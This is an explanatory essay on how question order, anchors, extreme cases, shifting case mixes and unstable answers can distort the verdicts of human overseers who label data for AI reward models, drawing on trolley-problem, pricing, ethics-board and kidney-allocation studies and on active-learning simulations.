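Schwitzgebel agrees that novices might learn something from the first case, but doubts that many experts did. A philosopher who has taught the trolley problem for years is unlikely to discover a new consideration in a short questionnaire. On perception, he replies that the size and frequency of order effects are what matter. In every type of case the two researchers had tried, the order shifted opinion by about 10 to 20 percentage points. The effects of one questionnaire probably wear off, but if a philosopher's opinion changes between Monday and Friday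 depending on what came up first, neither opinion is a good foundation for a theory.

The experts' verdicts on a disease case support part of this reply. In the 2015 study, participants chose between a programme that would certainly save some people and a gamble that might save everyone or no one. Among philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the question described how many would die, but 32% did when it described the same outcomes as how many would be saved. Participants then made a similar choice about a nuclear accident in the other wording, and their answers moved towards those the first wording had encouraged. A change of wording could hardly have taught them anything about the value of lives. Some may have noticed that the two choices were much alike and sensibly given the same answer, but that answer still depended partly on the wording they saw first.

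Schwitzgebel also notes that the question about the doctrine of double effect came after both trolley cases, so the gap between 46% and 62% is a genuine ordering effect by Horne and Livengood's own definition. This would be the most important result for the construction view, but it did not replicate in the 2015 study, where 62% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine when Switch came second and 59% when it came first. Schwitzgebel and Cushman note that only 66 philosophers were in conditions close to the original study's, too few to settle the matter.

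Non-philosophers, who are more like most overseers than philosophers are, did show a small but genuine ordering effect. They were more likely to endorse the doctrine when Switch came second (58%, against 51% when it came first), and the 2012 study had found the same. But those who saw Switch second were also more likely to rate the cases the same, so if they had been trying to justify their verdicts, they would have endorsed the doctrine less often. Schwitzgebel and Cushman say they have no explanation.

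### Why didn't the experts just remember?

The philosopher Regina Rini finds the results puzzling for another reason. Philosophers who know the trolley problem should be able to report the view they already hold, and the order of two cases in a questionnaire should not change what they remember. Peter Singer, for example, has written for over forty years about whether people who must save a drowning child must also help the distant poor. If someone asked him that question, he would remember his answer and would not need to work it out.

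In a comment on Schwitzgebel's reply, Rini finds it most plausible that some philosophers had never settled on a view and others had unstable reactions, so both had to produce an answer on the spot. That need not trouble philosophy unless these same people treat their own reactions as reliable evidence. Schwitzgebel replies that order had just as much effect on those who reported stable opinions, so people seem to be poor judges of their own stability. Rini isn't convinced that asking philosophers how stable their opinions were measured this, because few professionals like to call their opinions unstable. A better test would use philosophers who rely on these verdicts in their work.

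Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021) points out that only a handful of effects have been tested on moral philosophers, though it adds that later research has confirmed the earlier findings. Rini's argument suggests that experience might help an overseer with requests that come up every week, but it gives little reason to expect the same for rare cases, where she has no earlier answer to remember. Asking her whether the previous case influenced her may not help much either. In Troop and Lagnado's shipwreck study, 61% of participants thought their first verdict had not affected their second.

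### Choosing a sequence

Defenders of the revealing view can point out that the ranking of the cases was largely stable. In Wiegmann and colleagues' experiment, people put Push at or near the bottom and Switch at the top whichever end they started from. In the 2015 study, only 2% of participants rated Switch worse than Push or Drop. Evidently people had some view, independent of the order, of which killings were worse. But the average gap between Push and Switch was 1.92 points when people started with Switch and 0.52 when they started with Push. That difference matters because a reward model learns from how strongly people prefer one thing to another as well as from which they prefer.

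The line between acceptable and unacceptable moved much more, which is better evidence for the construction view. If the middle of the scale, 3.5, divides approval from disapproval, people who judged one case each and people who started with Switch both approved, on average, of the bottom three cases in the table. People who started with Push disapproved, on average, of all five. A developer who collected only the verdicts from people who started with Push would conclude that people object to every way of saving the workers.

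An algorithm could easily produce such a sequence. Suppose it starts with a request that every overseer refuses and then searches for the point at which they begin to approve. After each refusal, the reward model predicts that similar requests will be refused too, so the algorithm moves on to a slightly more innocent one, and the overseer's disapproval carries over to it. If every overseer starts with the same cases, their verdicts may all shift in the same direction, and their agreement will look like evidence that the line is in the right place. The small steps may not be necessary, since Push alone was enough to bring the average for Switch below 3.5 in Wiegmann and Okan's experiments.

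Shuffling the cases would help a developer detect the effect of order but would not remove it. If half the overseers started with Switch and half with Push, their average rating for Switch would be about 3.4, on the disapproving side of the scale, compared with 4.45 from people who judged it alone. The average would be lower because only one of the two orders changes the verdict much. A developer would also need some overseers who judge each case without seeing the others.

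A verdict on a case judged alone is not necessarily the right one. On the reflection view, people who have read about the lottery may understand the killing of the apprentice better than people who haven't. Letting people revise their early answers after they have seen every case would help show whether they have learned something, but Wiegmann and colleagues' program did not allow this, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman did not ask anyone to rate the first case again.

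Developers should also treat the examples in their instructions as part of the sequence. Reading about Push changed people's verdicts on Switch as much as judging it did, so a guide that opens with a vivid example of a request to refuse could influence overseers' verdicts before they have judged anything.

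## Do anchors, extreme cases and rare cases shift later judgements?

The trolley and shipwreck experiments changed the order of whole dilemmas. A labelling session can also influence an overseer through the first number or case she sees, how extreme the worst case is, and how often clear violations come up. Psychologists have studied these influences mostly with prices, colours and medical images. Some of the effects would change the point at which an overseer starts to refuse requests without changing her view of which request is worse, so how much they matter depends on what the developer asks her to do.

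### Prices from a random number

Anchoring is the shift of a later judgement towards a value or case seen earlier. In a 1974 demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the number of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number it landed on. They then asked for an estimate of the actual number of countries. People who had seen higher numbers on the wheel gave higher estimates, although they knew those numbers were random.

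Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, looked for the same effect in what people want. They showed 55 business students six products, including a cordless keyboard, wine and Belgian chocolates. They asked the students whether they would buy each product at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay, knowing that either answer might lead to a real purchase. The fifth of the students with the highest numbers offered $56 on average for the keyboard, while the fifth with the lowest offered $16. Yet more than 95% valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and the better wine above the ordinary one.

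Ariely and colleagues think the students had only a range of acceptable prices. Suppose someone would pay between $5 and $30 for the ordinary wine and between $10 and $50 for the better one. If she is first asked whether she would pay $25 for the ordinary wine, either answer fits her range. But once she has said yes, she has to value the better wine at more than $25 to be consistent. She treats her first answer as a precedent, so the consistency of her later answers is no evidence that she had a price in mind at the start.

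Plott's hypothesis suggests that people might find their real price with experience. To test this, researchers played 132 people an unpleasant 30-second noise, then asked some whether they would listen again for 10 cents and others whether they would for 50 cents. Everyone then named the lowest payment they would accept for noises of various lengths, over nine rounds. The 50-cent group asked for 60 cents on average and the 10-cent group for 40 cents. Both groups asked for more money for longer noises, but the gap did not close over the nine rounds. Participants had already heard the noise, so they had little left to discover about it.

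In another experiment, 44 students heard three different noises, each paired with a hypothetical payment. The payments were 10, then 50, then 90 cents for one group and the reverse for the other. By the third noise, both groups had seen the same three sums, but those who had started with 10 cents asked for 45 cents and those who had started with 90 asked for 63. This comes close to Horne and Livengood's definition of a genuine ordering effect. Someone who treated the three sums as evidence about a fair price should have reached the same figure in either order.

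The length of the first noise also mattered. People who had started with a 100-second noise asked for $5.56 to hear one of 300 seconds, while people who had started with 600 seconds asked for $3.65. Both groups had named fairly similar sums for their first noise, though one was six times as long as the other, and then adjusted up or down. Similarly, an overseer who rates harmfulness out of ten may give a middling score to the first request she sees, and then score a moderately harmful request higher if the first was mild than if it was shocking.

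### Does the effect hold up?

Attempts to repeat these results have had mixed success. *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* reports that the 2003 procedure had very weak effects on the prices of ordinary goods and none on the prices of lotteries. In *Anchoring in Economics* (2020), Li, Maniadis and Sedikides combined 53 studies of the prices people would pay or accept and found a moderate effect, smaller than the early studies had suggested. *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (2019) contrasts robust results in the classic tasks, where people estimate facts, with inconsistent results for preferences.

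The largest review, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, covers 2,601 results of all kinds. It reports an average effect of about 0.8 standard deviations, which remains large after a correction for publication bias. But the effect was smaller or absent when the anchor was a random number, when people just happened to see it, or when they had money at stake. The experiment with social security numbers used random anchors and real purchases, so it is not surprising that others have struggled to reproduce it.

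A developer therefore has little reason to worry about a case number in the corner of an overseer's screen. The reward model's suggested score, shown beside the answer she is about to rate, is a more serious concern. So is the first case of the session, because she judges it on the same scale as the rest.

### Precedents as anchors

An anchor can also be a decided case. Troop and Lagnado describe an experiment by Feldman and colleagues in which participants decided whether a musician had breached copyright by using 8% of someone else's music without permission. One precedent held that a sample of 1% was never a breach, and another that a sample of 50% always was. These precedents significantly influenced the verdicts, although neither covered a sample of 8%.

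The participants' judgements may partly reflect sensible inference, because a precedent is some evidence of how strict the law is and courts are supposed to pay attention to it. But legal decisions also show anchoring on numbers that have no such authority. Palo Alto University's *Anchoring effects might have undesirable consequences* summarises research in which prominent but possibly arbitrary numbers influenced damages and prison terms, though how much seemed to depend on the situation.

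Instructions for overseers contain similar precedents. One guide might include the rule that a chatbot should always help someone choose a strong password, and another the rule that it should never help someone attack a hospital. Hardly anyone would object to either rule, and neither determines whether the chatbot should help the man with the router. But if the copyright result also holds for overseers, those who read different guides could reach different verdicts on him. A developer who checked only whether overseers agreed with the examples would not notice this difference.

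### Consistent answers, different thresholds

An invented example shows why consistency checks can miss an anchor. Suppose every request has a risk score from 0 to 100, and an overseer approves those below her threshold. Without any influence the threshold would be 60, but the first case she sees pulls it towards itself:

threshold = 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × first case shown

An algorithm searches for her threshold by repeatedly halving the interval that could contain it. If the first request is at 80, her threshold is 64. She refuses that request, approves those at 40 and 60, refuses those at 70 and 65, and the search settles on 64. If the first request is at 20, her threshold is 52. She approves that request, refuses one at 60, approves those at 40 and 50, refuses one at 55, and the search settles on 52. Her answers are consistent within each session, but she approves the request at 60 in the first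 and refuses it in the second.

Choosing the first case at random would not solve the problem. If first cases are spread evenly from 0 to 100, they average 50, so the thresholds average 58 instead of 60. The developer would do better to compare the two groups. A 60-point difference in the first case moved the threshold by 12 points, a pull of 0.2, and the developer can use that figure to work back to 60.

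That calculation assumes the overseer already had a threshold of 60. If she instead began with a range, as Ariely and colleagues propose for the wine, and would have accepted any threshold between 50 and 65, she could still give the same answers in both sessions. The developer's formula would still produce 60, but the choice of 60 from within that range would come from the formula rather than her values.

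### How an extreme case changes a rating

Anchoring pulls a judgement towards an earlier case. An extreme case can also push judgements away from itself, by making everything else look mild. In 1965 the psychologist Allen Parducci proposed range-frequency theory, according to which people judge a thing by its position among the others they have seen:

J = wR + (1 − w)F

J is the judgement, on a scale from 0 to 1. R is the item's position in the range, which is its distance from the lowest value divided by the distance between the lowest and highest values. F is its position in the ranking, which is the share of the other items below it. The weight w is how much R counts compared with F.

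Suppose an overseer has seen five requests with severities of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and that w is 0.5. The request at 4 is three quarters of the way up the range and above three of the four others, so R and F are both 0.75, and so is J. If she then sees a request at 10, such as the hospital attack, the request at 4 is only a third of the way up the new range and above three of the five others, so its J falls to (0.33 + 0.6)/2, or about 0.47. If she refuses every request with a J of 0.6 or more, she would have refused the request at 4 before seeing the one at 10, but would approve it afterwards.

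The request at 3 falls from 0.5 to 0.31, and the request at 4 still ranks above it. In this model an extreme case can't reverse the order of two others, because the more severe request always has a higher R and a higher F. But the extreme case shrinks the gap between these two requests from 0.25 to 0.16.

The trolley experiments mostly found the opposite effect on approval, since people judged flipping the switch more harshly after the case of the man pushed to his death. The shipwreck verdicts moved away from the previous case, as range-frequency theory would predict. A developer can't reliably predict from any of these theories whether the hospital attack will make overseers stricter or more lenient about the router, and so would have to test it.

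### A changed scale or a changed value?

An overseer may give a request a lower harm rating because they are using the scale differently, even if they think the request is just as harmful as before. Similarly, a teacher who has just read a brilliant essay may give the next one a B instead of an A without thinking any less of it, because they now reserve an A for better work. Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon argued in 2012 that much of what psychologists call anchoring works like this. On their scale-distortion account, an anchor changes how people use the response scale but not their impression of the thing they are rating. In their experiments, a numerical anchor influenced later answers on the same scale but not related judgements on similar scales.

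One way to tell the two apart is to ask the question again without the scale. After one of their noise experiments, Ariely and colleagues had participants rank the noise among ten other annoyances, such as missing a bus by a few seconds and buying spoiled milk. The random number had changed the price people wanted for hearing the noise, but not how annoying they ranked it. Frederick and Mochon's account fits this result well.

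Scale distortion fits another of the experiments less well, because people made real choices between two unpleasant things. Ariely and colleagues gave 59 people a taste of vinegar mixed with Gatorade and a sample of the noise. They asked half of them whether they would rather have a medium-sized drink or one minute of the noise, and asked the others about three minutes. Everyone then chose between the drink and noises of various lengths, knowing that they would have to go through with one of their choices. On average, the one-minute group preferred the noise until it reached 82 seconds and the three-minute group until it reached 162, so a typical member of only the first group would choose the drink over two minutes of noise. Scale distortion may still have contributed, because both the anchor and the list of options were in units of time.

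Context can apparently alter perception as well. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* (2025) reports an experiment in which people judged how similar colours were, without sorting them into categories. The similarities they perceived depended on whether the colours were split equally between two categories or 90% came from one.

Developers can partly correct for a changed use of the scale, for instance by adjusting each overseer's ratings to a common average and spread, but this does not correct a changed verdict. Suppose an overseer rates the router request 7 out of 10 for harm on an ordinary day and 5 after the hospital attack. The developer could ask her on both days whether the chatbot should help the man. If she says no both times, only her use of the numbers has changed. But if the developer has already set a rule that the chatbot refuses any request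 rated 6 or more, the chatbot will help him once the rating falls to 5, whatever the reason it fell.

### The appeal of the middle option

Extreme options can also influence choices that involve no ratings. Simonson and Tversky described the compromise effect, in which an option becomes more popular when it lies between two others. In an example from 1992, people split evenly between a camera at about $170 and a better one at about $240. When the researchers added a still better camera at about $470, 57% chose the middle one, 22% the cheapest and 21% the most expensive.

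When the expensive camera was added, the cheapest model lost buyers and the $240 model gained them, although the $240 model is more like the expensive camera and would be expected to lose more buyers to it. Under the formula that reward models use, the even split means that the two cheaper cameras have the same score. With the third camera present, a preference of 57 to 22 implies that the $240 model scores about 0.95 higher than the cheapest, although neither camera has changed.

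Some developers have overseers rank several answers at once, then split the ranking into pairs. Suppose one answer refuses to help the man with the router and another gives him general advice about resetting it. Adding a third answer with detailed instructions for breaking into any router could make the general advice look like a sensible compromise. The reward model would then learn to score the advice above the refusal, and the data would contain no record of the third answer's influence on that preference. Showing only two answers at a time avoids the problem within a single question, though overseers may still remember an extreme answer from an earlier question.

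### When clear violations become rare

Judgements can also shift when the mix of cases changes during a session, even if no single case stands out. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, asked people to act as an ethics board and decide whether to allow each of 240 proposed studies. For some participants, clearly unethical proposals became rarer after the first 96. By the last 48, these participants were rejecting more of the ambiguous proposals than they had at the start. The judgements of participants who saw a constant mix did not change.

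Levari and colleagues studied the effect more thoroughly with dots that ranged from very purple to very blue. As blue dots became rare, people began to call purple ones blue. They did so even when the researchers warned them that blue dots would become rarer, or told them to be consistent and paid them for it. The effect also appeared when the change was sudden. When blue dots became more common, people called fewer dots blue. The researchers did not repeat these checks with the ethics proposals, where a warning might work better.

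Whether such a shift is a mistake depends on the question. Levari and colleagues point out that a shopper should start to count speckled bananas as ripe when yellow ones run short, but a police officer should not start to count jaywalking as assault when violent crime falls. An overseer picking the best available answer is like the shopper, but when she decides whether the chatbot should refuse a request, she is closer to the police officer. If her standard for refusal shifts, it is hard to call that learning, because the absence of worse requests is no reason to refuse this one.

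Albrecht and Spektor discuss an explanation from range-frequency theory in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (2025). In the earlier example, the requests had severities from 1 to 5. If a mild request at 1.5 replaces the one at 4, the range stays the same, but the request at 3 is now second from the top, so its score rises from 0.5 to about 0.63. An overseer with a cut-off of 0.6 would start to refuse it. If a request at 10 also replaces the one at 5, the score falls to 0.49. Albrecht and Spektor report that Levari found a similar pattern in 2022, when widening the range of the rare category reduced or removed the effect.

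The theory does not explain every result. Albrecht and Spektor cite experiments in which the effect appeared when people judged the size of women's bodies but not men's, whereas an account based only on the mix of cases would predict it for both. They also trained a small neural network on a changing mix, and it made the opposite error, correctly classifying only 61% of the rare cases but practically all of the common ones. The network was far simpler than a language model, so its errors are a poor guide to those of an AI judge, but they do suggest that a simulated overseer need not make the same mistakes as people.

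The effect can also be small. In *'Concept creep' in perceptions of mental illness*, Speerforck, Jürgensen and colleagues (2024) asked 138 students whether each of 240 descriptions was part of a mental illness. As descriptions of severe illness fell from a third of the total to about 4%, the students' idea of mental illness widened slightly. The study had only about a 65% chance of detecting an effect of that size, so the result needs repeating.

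Active learning could easily change the mix of cases in the same way. Early in a session, the algorithm may select some flagrant requests because the reward model can't yet predict how overseers will judge them. Once it can, the algorithm moves on to borderline requests. If overseers respond as the ethics boards did, they will refuse more and more of these, and the chatbot will learn to be stricter than the overseers were at the start.

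### Why feedback can reverse the effect

People who look for rare things often make the opposite mistake and miss them. In laboratory versions of tasks such as screening luggage, the share of targets that people miss can rise from 10% to 30% or 40% when targets become rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that when targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, but no worse at telling targets from other things.

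Researchers separate these two changes with a little arithmetic. Let H be the share of targets that a person reports and FA the share of other items that she reports by mistake. The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Then

sensitivity = z(H) − z(FA)

criterion = −(z(H) + z(FA)) / 2

An overseer who flags 84% of harmful requests and 16% of harmless ones has a sensitivity of about 2 and a criterion of 0. If she later flags 69% of the harmful ones and 7% of the harmless ones, her sensitivity is still about 2, but her criterion has risen to about 0.5. She can tell the two apart as well as before, but she needs more evidence before she flags a request. The ethics boards instead moved towards flagging more.

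The direction of the shift depends largely on whether people find out after each answer if they were right. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, asked 25 novices and 21 medical professionals to pick out images of abnormal blood cells that are often a sign of leukaemia. When the share of abnormal cells fell from 50% to 20%, both groups became more reluctant to report them if they received feedback, but neither changed significantly without it. The professionals shifted less than the novices.

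Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, found much the same when 803 people judged images of moles and skin cancers on a phone app. When people received feedback on one set of images, the effect also carried over to the next set. They remained more reluctant to report cancer if it had been rare in the earlier set, and were readier to report it if it had been common. Sets without feedback had no reliable effect on the next. The delay between sets, which could be a day or more, made no significant difference.

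Lyu and colleagues suggest that feedback tells people how rare the targets are. Someone who mostly answers "no" and keeps hearing that she was right will conclude that she should seldom say "yes". Without feedback, she knows only how often she has said "no" and may wonder whether that is too often. Caruso and colleagues' comparison supports the role of feedback, since the shift was about one standard deviation larger in studies that gave feedback after every answer. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which suggests publication bias, so the true effects are probably smaller than reported.

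Work experience also gives limited protection against errors on rare cases. In an experiment reported in *When experience does not promote expertise* (Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson, 2021), people who checked identity cards for a living missed more fakes when only 10% of the cards were fake. They wrongly rejected more genuine cards when genuine cards were rare. Non-professionals showed the same pattern.

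No one can confirm an overseer's verdict on the router the way a pathologist can confirm what a cell is. Lyu and colleagues note that concepts widen most reliably when people get no feedback, don't know how common the targets are, and have no clear standard to apply. Overseers who judge moral edge cases often face these conditions. A developer could supply feedback by mixing in test cases with agreed answers. That might stop overseers' standards from drifting, but it would also teach them where the developer draws the line, so their later verdicts would be weaker evidence of where they would have drawn it themselves.

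### Ratings, cut-offs and comparisons

None of these experiments tested people who label answers for AI training. The studies of AI feedback described earlier reworded requests or swapped the answers people had chosen, but did not vary the first case, the most extreme case or the share of clear violations. The experimental results may not fully apply to people who oversee AI, especially those who work from detailed written rules.

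If these effects carry over, ratings and cut-offs are the most vulnerable. A first case, an extreme case or a change in the mix of cases can move an overseer's ratings up or down together, which changes decisions if the cut-off stays fixed. Comparisons of two answers should be safer, since anchors changed the prices people put on products and annoyances but not how they ranked them. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* also reports that anchoring vanished in two studies that used a visual scale or a choice between two options, although these were designed to allow faster responses, not to test comparisons as a remedy.

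Anchors and extreme cases can still affect some comparisons. When one answer is more helpful and the other more cautious, the overseer has to decide how much caution to give up for more help. An anchor changed people's choices between the vinegar drink and the noise, which required a similar trade-off. If the developer also asks the overseer how strongly she prefers one answer, she has to give a rating, which an extreme case can compress.

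Comparing two answers can also require a cut-off. Developers often ask overseers to choose between an answer that helps and one that refuses. The overseer then has to decide whether the request is bad enough to refuse, as the ethics boards did for each proposal. A developer could test whether the mix of cases affects this choice by giving two groups the same pairs of answers to forty borderline requests, mixed with many flagrant requests for one group and very few for the other. If the group that saw few flagrant requests chose refusal more often for the borderline ones, using pairs would not have protected the labels from the effect.

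## Are answers least stable on the cases that algorithms choose to ask about?

People sometimes change their answers even when nobody has tried to influence them. Response stability is how often a person gives the same answer to the same case at different times. If stability is lowest on the cases that active learning selects, a developer who uses active learning to save money will spend most of the budget on the answers that people are least likely to repeat.

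### The same patients, several days apart

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The descriptions covered eight features, including how many years of life the patient would gain, how many children depended on them and whether they had committed violent crimes. Participants judged 60 pairs in each session, and the same six pairs came up twice in every session. The results cover 404 people who completed three to five sessions, usually about two days apart, so each person judged each repeated pair six to ten times. The researchers shuffled the features and swapped the patients' positions to make the pairs harder to recognise.

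On average, 6% to 20% of a person's answers differed from their usual one, depending on the pair. Someone who tossed a coin every time would score 34% to 38%, not 50%, because one side usually comes up more often in six to ten tosses and would count as their usual answer. The rate for the least stable pair was therefore more than half what guessing would produce.

In the two most stable pairs, seven of the eight features favoured the same patient. People changed their answers significantly more often when the features were evenly split, with two or four on each side. The evenly split pairs are edge cases in the sense that they set principles against each other, such as saving the most years of life and protecting the most children.

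### Distance from a person's own line

The researchers also measured how difficult each pair was for each participant. They used her answers to the other pairs to estimate how much weight she gave each feature, then calculated

difficulty = −|sum over all features of weight × (A's value − B's value)|

Suppose she gives a weight of 0.2 to each year of life gained and 0.6 to each child. Patient A would gain ten more years than patient B, but B has three more children. The years count for 2.0 and the children for 1.8, so the difficulty is −0.2, close to zero, where she would have no preference. If the patients had the same number of children, the difficulty would be −2. Under the formula that reward models use, she would choose A about 55% of the time in the first case and 88% in the second, so she would depart from her usual answer about 45% of the time on the close pair and 12% on the clear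 one.

People changed their answers more often on pairs near their own line. Their answers were also less stable if they weighed many features, and slightly less stable if they took longer to decide. That last result makes carelessness a less likely explanation, since careless people would presumably answer quickly.

But instability near the line is not evidence against a fixed true objective, since the person in the example had fixed weights and still changed her answer almost half the time on the close pair. A change in the weights themselves would be better evidence. To look for this, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session's answers and compared the models' predictions. The predictions agreed less as the time between sessions grew, which should not happen if weights are fixed and only random error varies. However, the correlation was only −0.12, and the study lasted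 no more than about two weeks.

### Simpler rules and shifting weights

Participants changed in different ways. The researchers divided them at the median twice, by how stable their answers were and by how well the models of their successive sessions agreed. The 196 people with stable answers tended to simplify, relying more and more on whichever feature mattered most to them. Another 55 gave unstable answers although their estimated weights changed little, and they went on weighing many features throughout. The remaining 153 also weighed many features, but how much each one counted shifted considerably between sessions. (Dividing people at the median always labels half of them unstable, so the sizes of these groups do not show how common instability is.)

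The reflection view could explain the simplification. After judging dozens of pairs, someone may realise that years of life matter most to her. Or she may just be tired of comparing eight numbers sixty times. Keswani and colleagues argue that a developer should train on the later answers if people have worked out their preferences, but perhaps not if they are tired. They concede that a record of choices does not show which has happened.

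Whatever the cause, instability made people harder to predict. Small neural networks, each trained on one person's answers, had error rates 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and weights both shifted than for people whose answers and weights both stayed stable. For most of the sessions that the researchers trained the networks on, the shifting group's error rate also rose as more questions passed.

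### Which cases the algorithms select

Active learning algorithms differ in how often they would ask about pairs near a person's line. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) compares two. One, the version-space algorithm, finds the line that best separates the pairs on which a person chose A from those on which she chose B, then asks about the pair closest to that line.

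The Bayesian algorithm keeps many possible sets of weights, each with a probability, and selects the pair whose answer should reveal the most about which set is right. The expected gain of 0.40 bits in the trolley example came from the same kind of calculation, and ReQueST's uncertainty criterion resembles it. As in the trolley example, a pair scores low if the person would hesitate no matter which set was right.

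The version-space algorithm works from an estimated line. Early in a session, that estimate may be far from the person's real line, so a pair that is balanced according to the estimate may be easy for her. As the estimate improves, more of the pairs the algorithm chooses are close calls for her. If overseers are like the kidney participants, their answers should become less stable as the session goes on, even if they are not tired. The kidney study could not test this prediction because the researchers generated the other pairs at random.

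### Simulated people who change their minds

The 2024 paper compared both algorithms with random questions, using simulated respondents. Each respondent had random weights for 3 to 15 features and answered up to 50 questions. The researchers then checked how many of 1,000 new pairs the learned model predicted correctly. When the weights stayed fixed, both algorithms did better than random questions.

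The researchers then changed each respondent's weights once, after 10, 20 or 30 questions. In one version, the respondent dropped every feature except the most important, a more drastic form of the simplification seen in the kidney study. With five features and a change after ten questions, the Bayesian algorithm outperformed random questions again within about ten more. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both algorithms did no better than random questions and sometimes did worse. They recovered slowly because they used outdated answers both to estimate the weights and to select the next question. The patients in the kidney study had eight features, so we can't tell from the number of features alone which result would apply to them.

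Active learning also lost much of its advantage when the algorithms assumed the wrong kind of reasoning. Some simulated respondents followed if-then rules, such as giving priority to patients over 50 regardless of exact age, while the algorithms assumed that they added up weighted features. With few features, neither algorithm beat random questions, and with many features the Bayesian one was only marginally better. An overseer who never helps anyone into a device without proof of ownership is also following a rule rather than adding up weighted features.

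Active learning can still help when people make random errors on close calls. In one simulation, respondents valued both options correctly but made random errors in choosing, which affected close pairs most. The version-space algorithm lost its advantage when the errors were large, but the Bayesian algorithm still did better than random questions. In another simulation, the weights varied randomly from one question to the next, and neither algorithm helped much unless the variation was small. The kidney participants whose weights shifted are more like the respondents in this second simulation, but their weights may have been steadier within a session than between sessions.

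Because the respondents were simulated, their weights changed at a preset point regardless of which questions they had answered. The simulations therefore leave out the possibility that matters most on the construction view, that the selected questions themselves change people's answers.

Tests on recorded human answers also leave out the effect that an algorithm's sequence of questions might have on people's answers. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) reports a test on Anthropic's dataset of human comparisons. Choosing the pairs that the reward model was least sure about started slowly but eventually worked about as well as the researchers' own method. But each pair in the dataset has one fixed label, which someone gave after seeing a different sequence, so the algorithm gets the same answer whatever order it chooses.

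### What wrong labels on close pairs cost

A wrong label on a close pair may seem harmless, since neither answer is much better than the other. Wu, who had found that people rarely notice when someone swaps their choices, tested this by training reward models on deliberately damaged data from the same Anthropic dataset. The "close" pairs were those with the smallest gaps between the two answers' scores.

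When Wu reversed the labels on the closest 30% of pairs, the smaller of two reward models changed its preference on 40% of the test pairs. It changed 23% when Wu reversed the clearest 30%, and 20% when Wu reversed a random 30%. Reversing a random half of all labels, which leaves nothing to learn from, changed 44%. The reversed labels therefore affected the model's preferences well beyond the mislabelled pairs. Wu suggests that close pairs contribute disproportionately to what a reward model learns, but the experiment did not test this.

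Wu produced this damage artificially, by reversing every label in the closest group. Completely undecided people would get only about half of those labels "wrong", and even on the least stable kidney pair, people departed from their usual answer only about a fifth of the time. Ordinary instability should therefore do less harm per pair, but active learning increases the share of close pairs. Suppose that people depart from their usual answer on 20% of close pairs and 6% of clear ones. If 30% of randomly chosen pairs are close, about 10% of the labels will be unrepresentative, and this rises to about 17% if an algorithm raises the share of close pairs to 80%.

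For comparison, reversing a random 16% of labels was enough to halve the average gap between the smaller model's scores for preferred and rejected answers. For the larger model, it took about 33%. A developer might not notice a smaller share of reversed labels, because accuracy on the test pairs fell by less than one percentage point when Wu reversed 10% of them.

### Four kinds of answer

Developers could try to identify the unreliable answers and treat them differently. Ghafouri and colleagues add two categories to the non-attitudes and constructed preferences described earlier. A measurement artifact comes from a fault in the task or a misunderstanding of it. For example, one person rated a chatbot reply that merely repeated the user's message 47 and then 1, presumably because they had not read it properly both times. A genuine preference reflects a real attitude, even if the person has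 not fully settled it.

They test whether a person answers consistently when she sees the same item again, reworded, or with its options reordered, and when she judges related items. They suggest discarding non-attitudes or giving them less weight, improving the questions that produce constructed preferences, correcting the faults behind artifacts, and training on genuine preferences.

The tests separate the categories less neatly than this suggests. Ghafouri and colleagues treat instability over time as a sign of a non-attitude, but the kidney participants changed their answers over time on a question that most people care about. Ghafouri and colleagues also suggest that order effects may mean a person is not engaging properly with the task, but the trolley experiments found these effects in philosophers who had stopped to think.

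Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 cases in which someone gave the same exchange ratings at least 15 points apart. They counted 25 non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, four artifacts and one genuine preference. In the genuine case, a chatbot agreed that anyone who leads an insurrection is not a good person, and the overseer rated the reply 63 one time and 85 another. The researchers called this preference genuine partly because the scores and the gap between them were moderate. On the reflection view, many of the 14 constructed preferences might also count as genuine, as attitudes that people had not finished working out.

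These cases also complicate the claim that people's answers are least stable on edge cases. Eighteen involved greetings, thanks or similar exchanges, eight involved factual questions, and only four raised contested values. However, the sample includes only exchanges that recur word for word, and greetings are much more likely to do so than moral dilemmas.

The reworded requests allow a fairer comparison. Only two versions of each request are compared, and 5% of people rated the two versions of a harmless question about Goldman Sachs executives more than 30 points apart. For two requests about finding weaknesses in an app, which people rated near the middle of the harm scale on average, 22% did. This fits the idea that answers are less stable on close calls. But the share was 24% for the requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls, which are extreme. The technical language may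 have confused people, and this was the only extreme pair.

### Removing inconsistent overseers

Ghafouri and colleagues simulated panels of five people, as a developer might use. Removing the more inconsistent overseers flipped the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. The more consistent half of the overseers also rated requests 13 points more harmful on average, and the researchers conclude from this that inconsistency biases the data towards permissiveness.

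However, their measure of inconsistency compared how much a person's ratings varied across different requests on one theme, such as privacy, with how much the same number of her ratings varied when picked at random. It did not measure how often people changed their answer to the same question. Suppose one overseer rates every request about break-ins at 90, whether it concerns a router or a burglary, while another rates the router request at 30 and the burglary at 95. The measure would tend to class the second overseer as less consistent, although she may be the more careful judge. Removing overseers who make such distinctions within a theme could by itself make the labels stricter.

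The appendix also reports that 17 verdicts flipped when only the more consistent half voted and 11 flipped when only the less consistent half did. Almost any change in who votes will flip some verdicts, especially when the panels are small.

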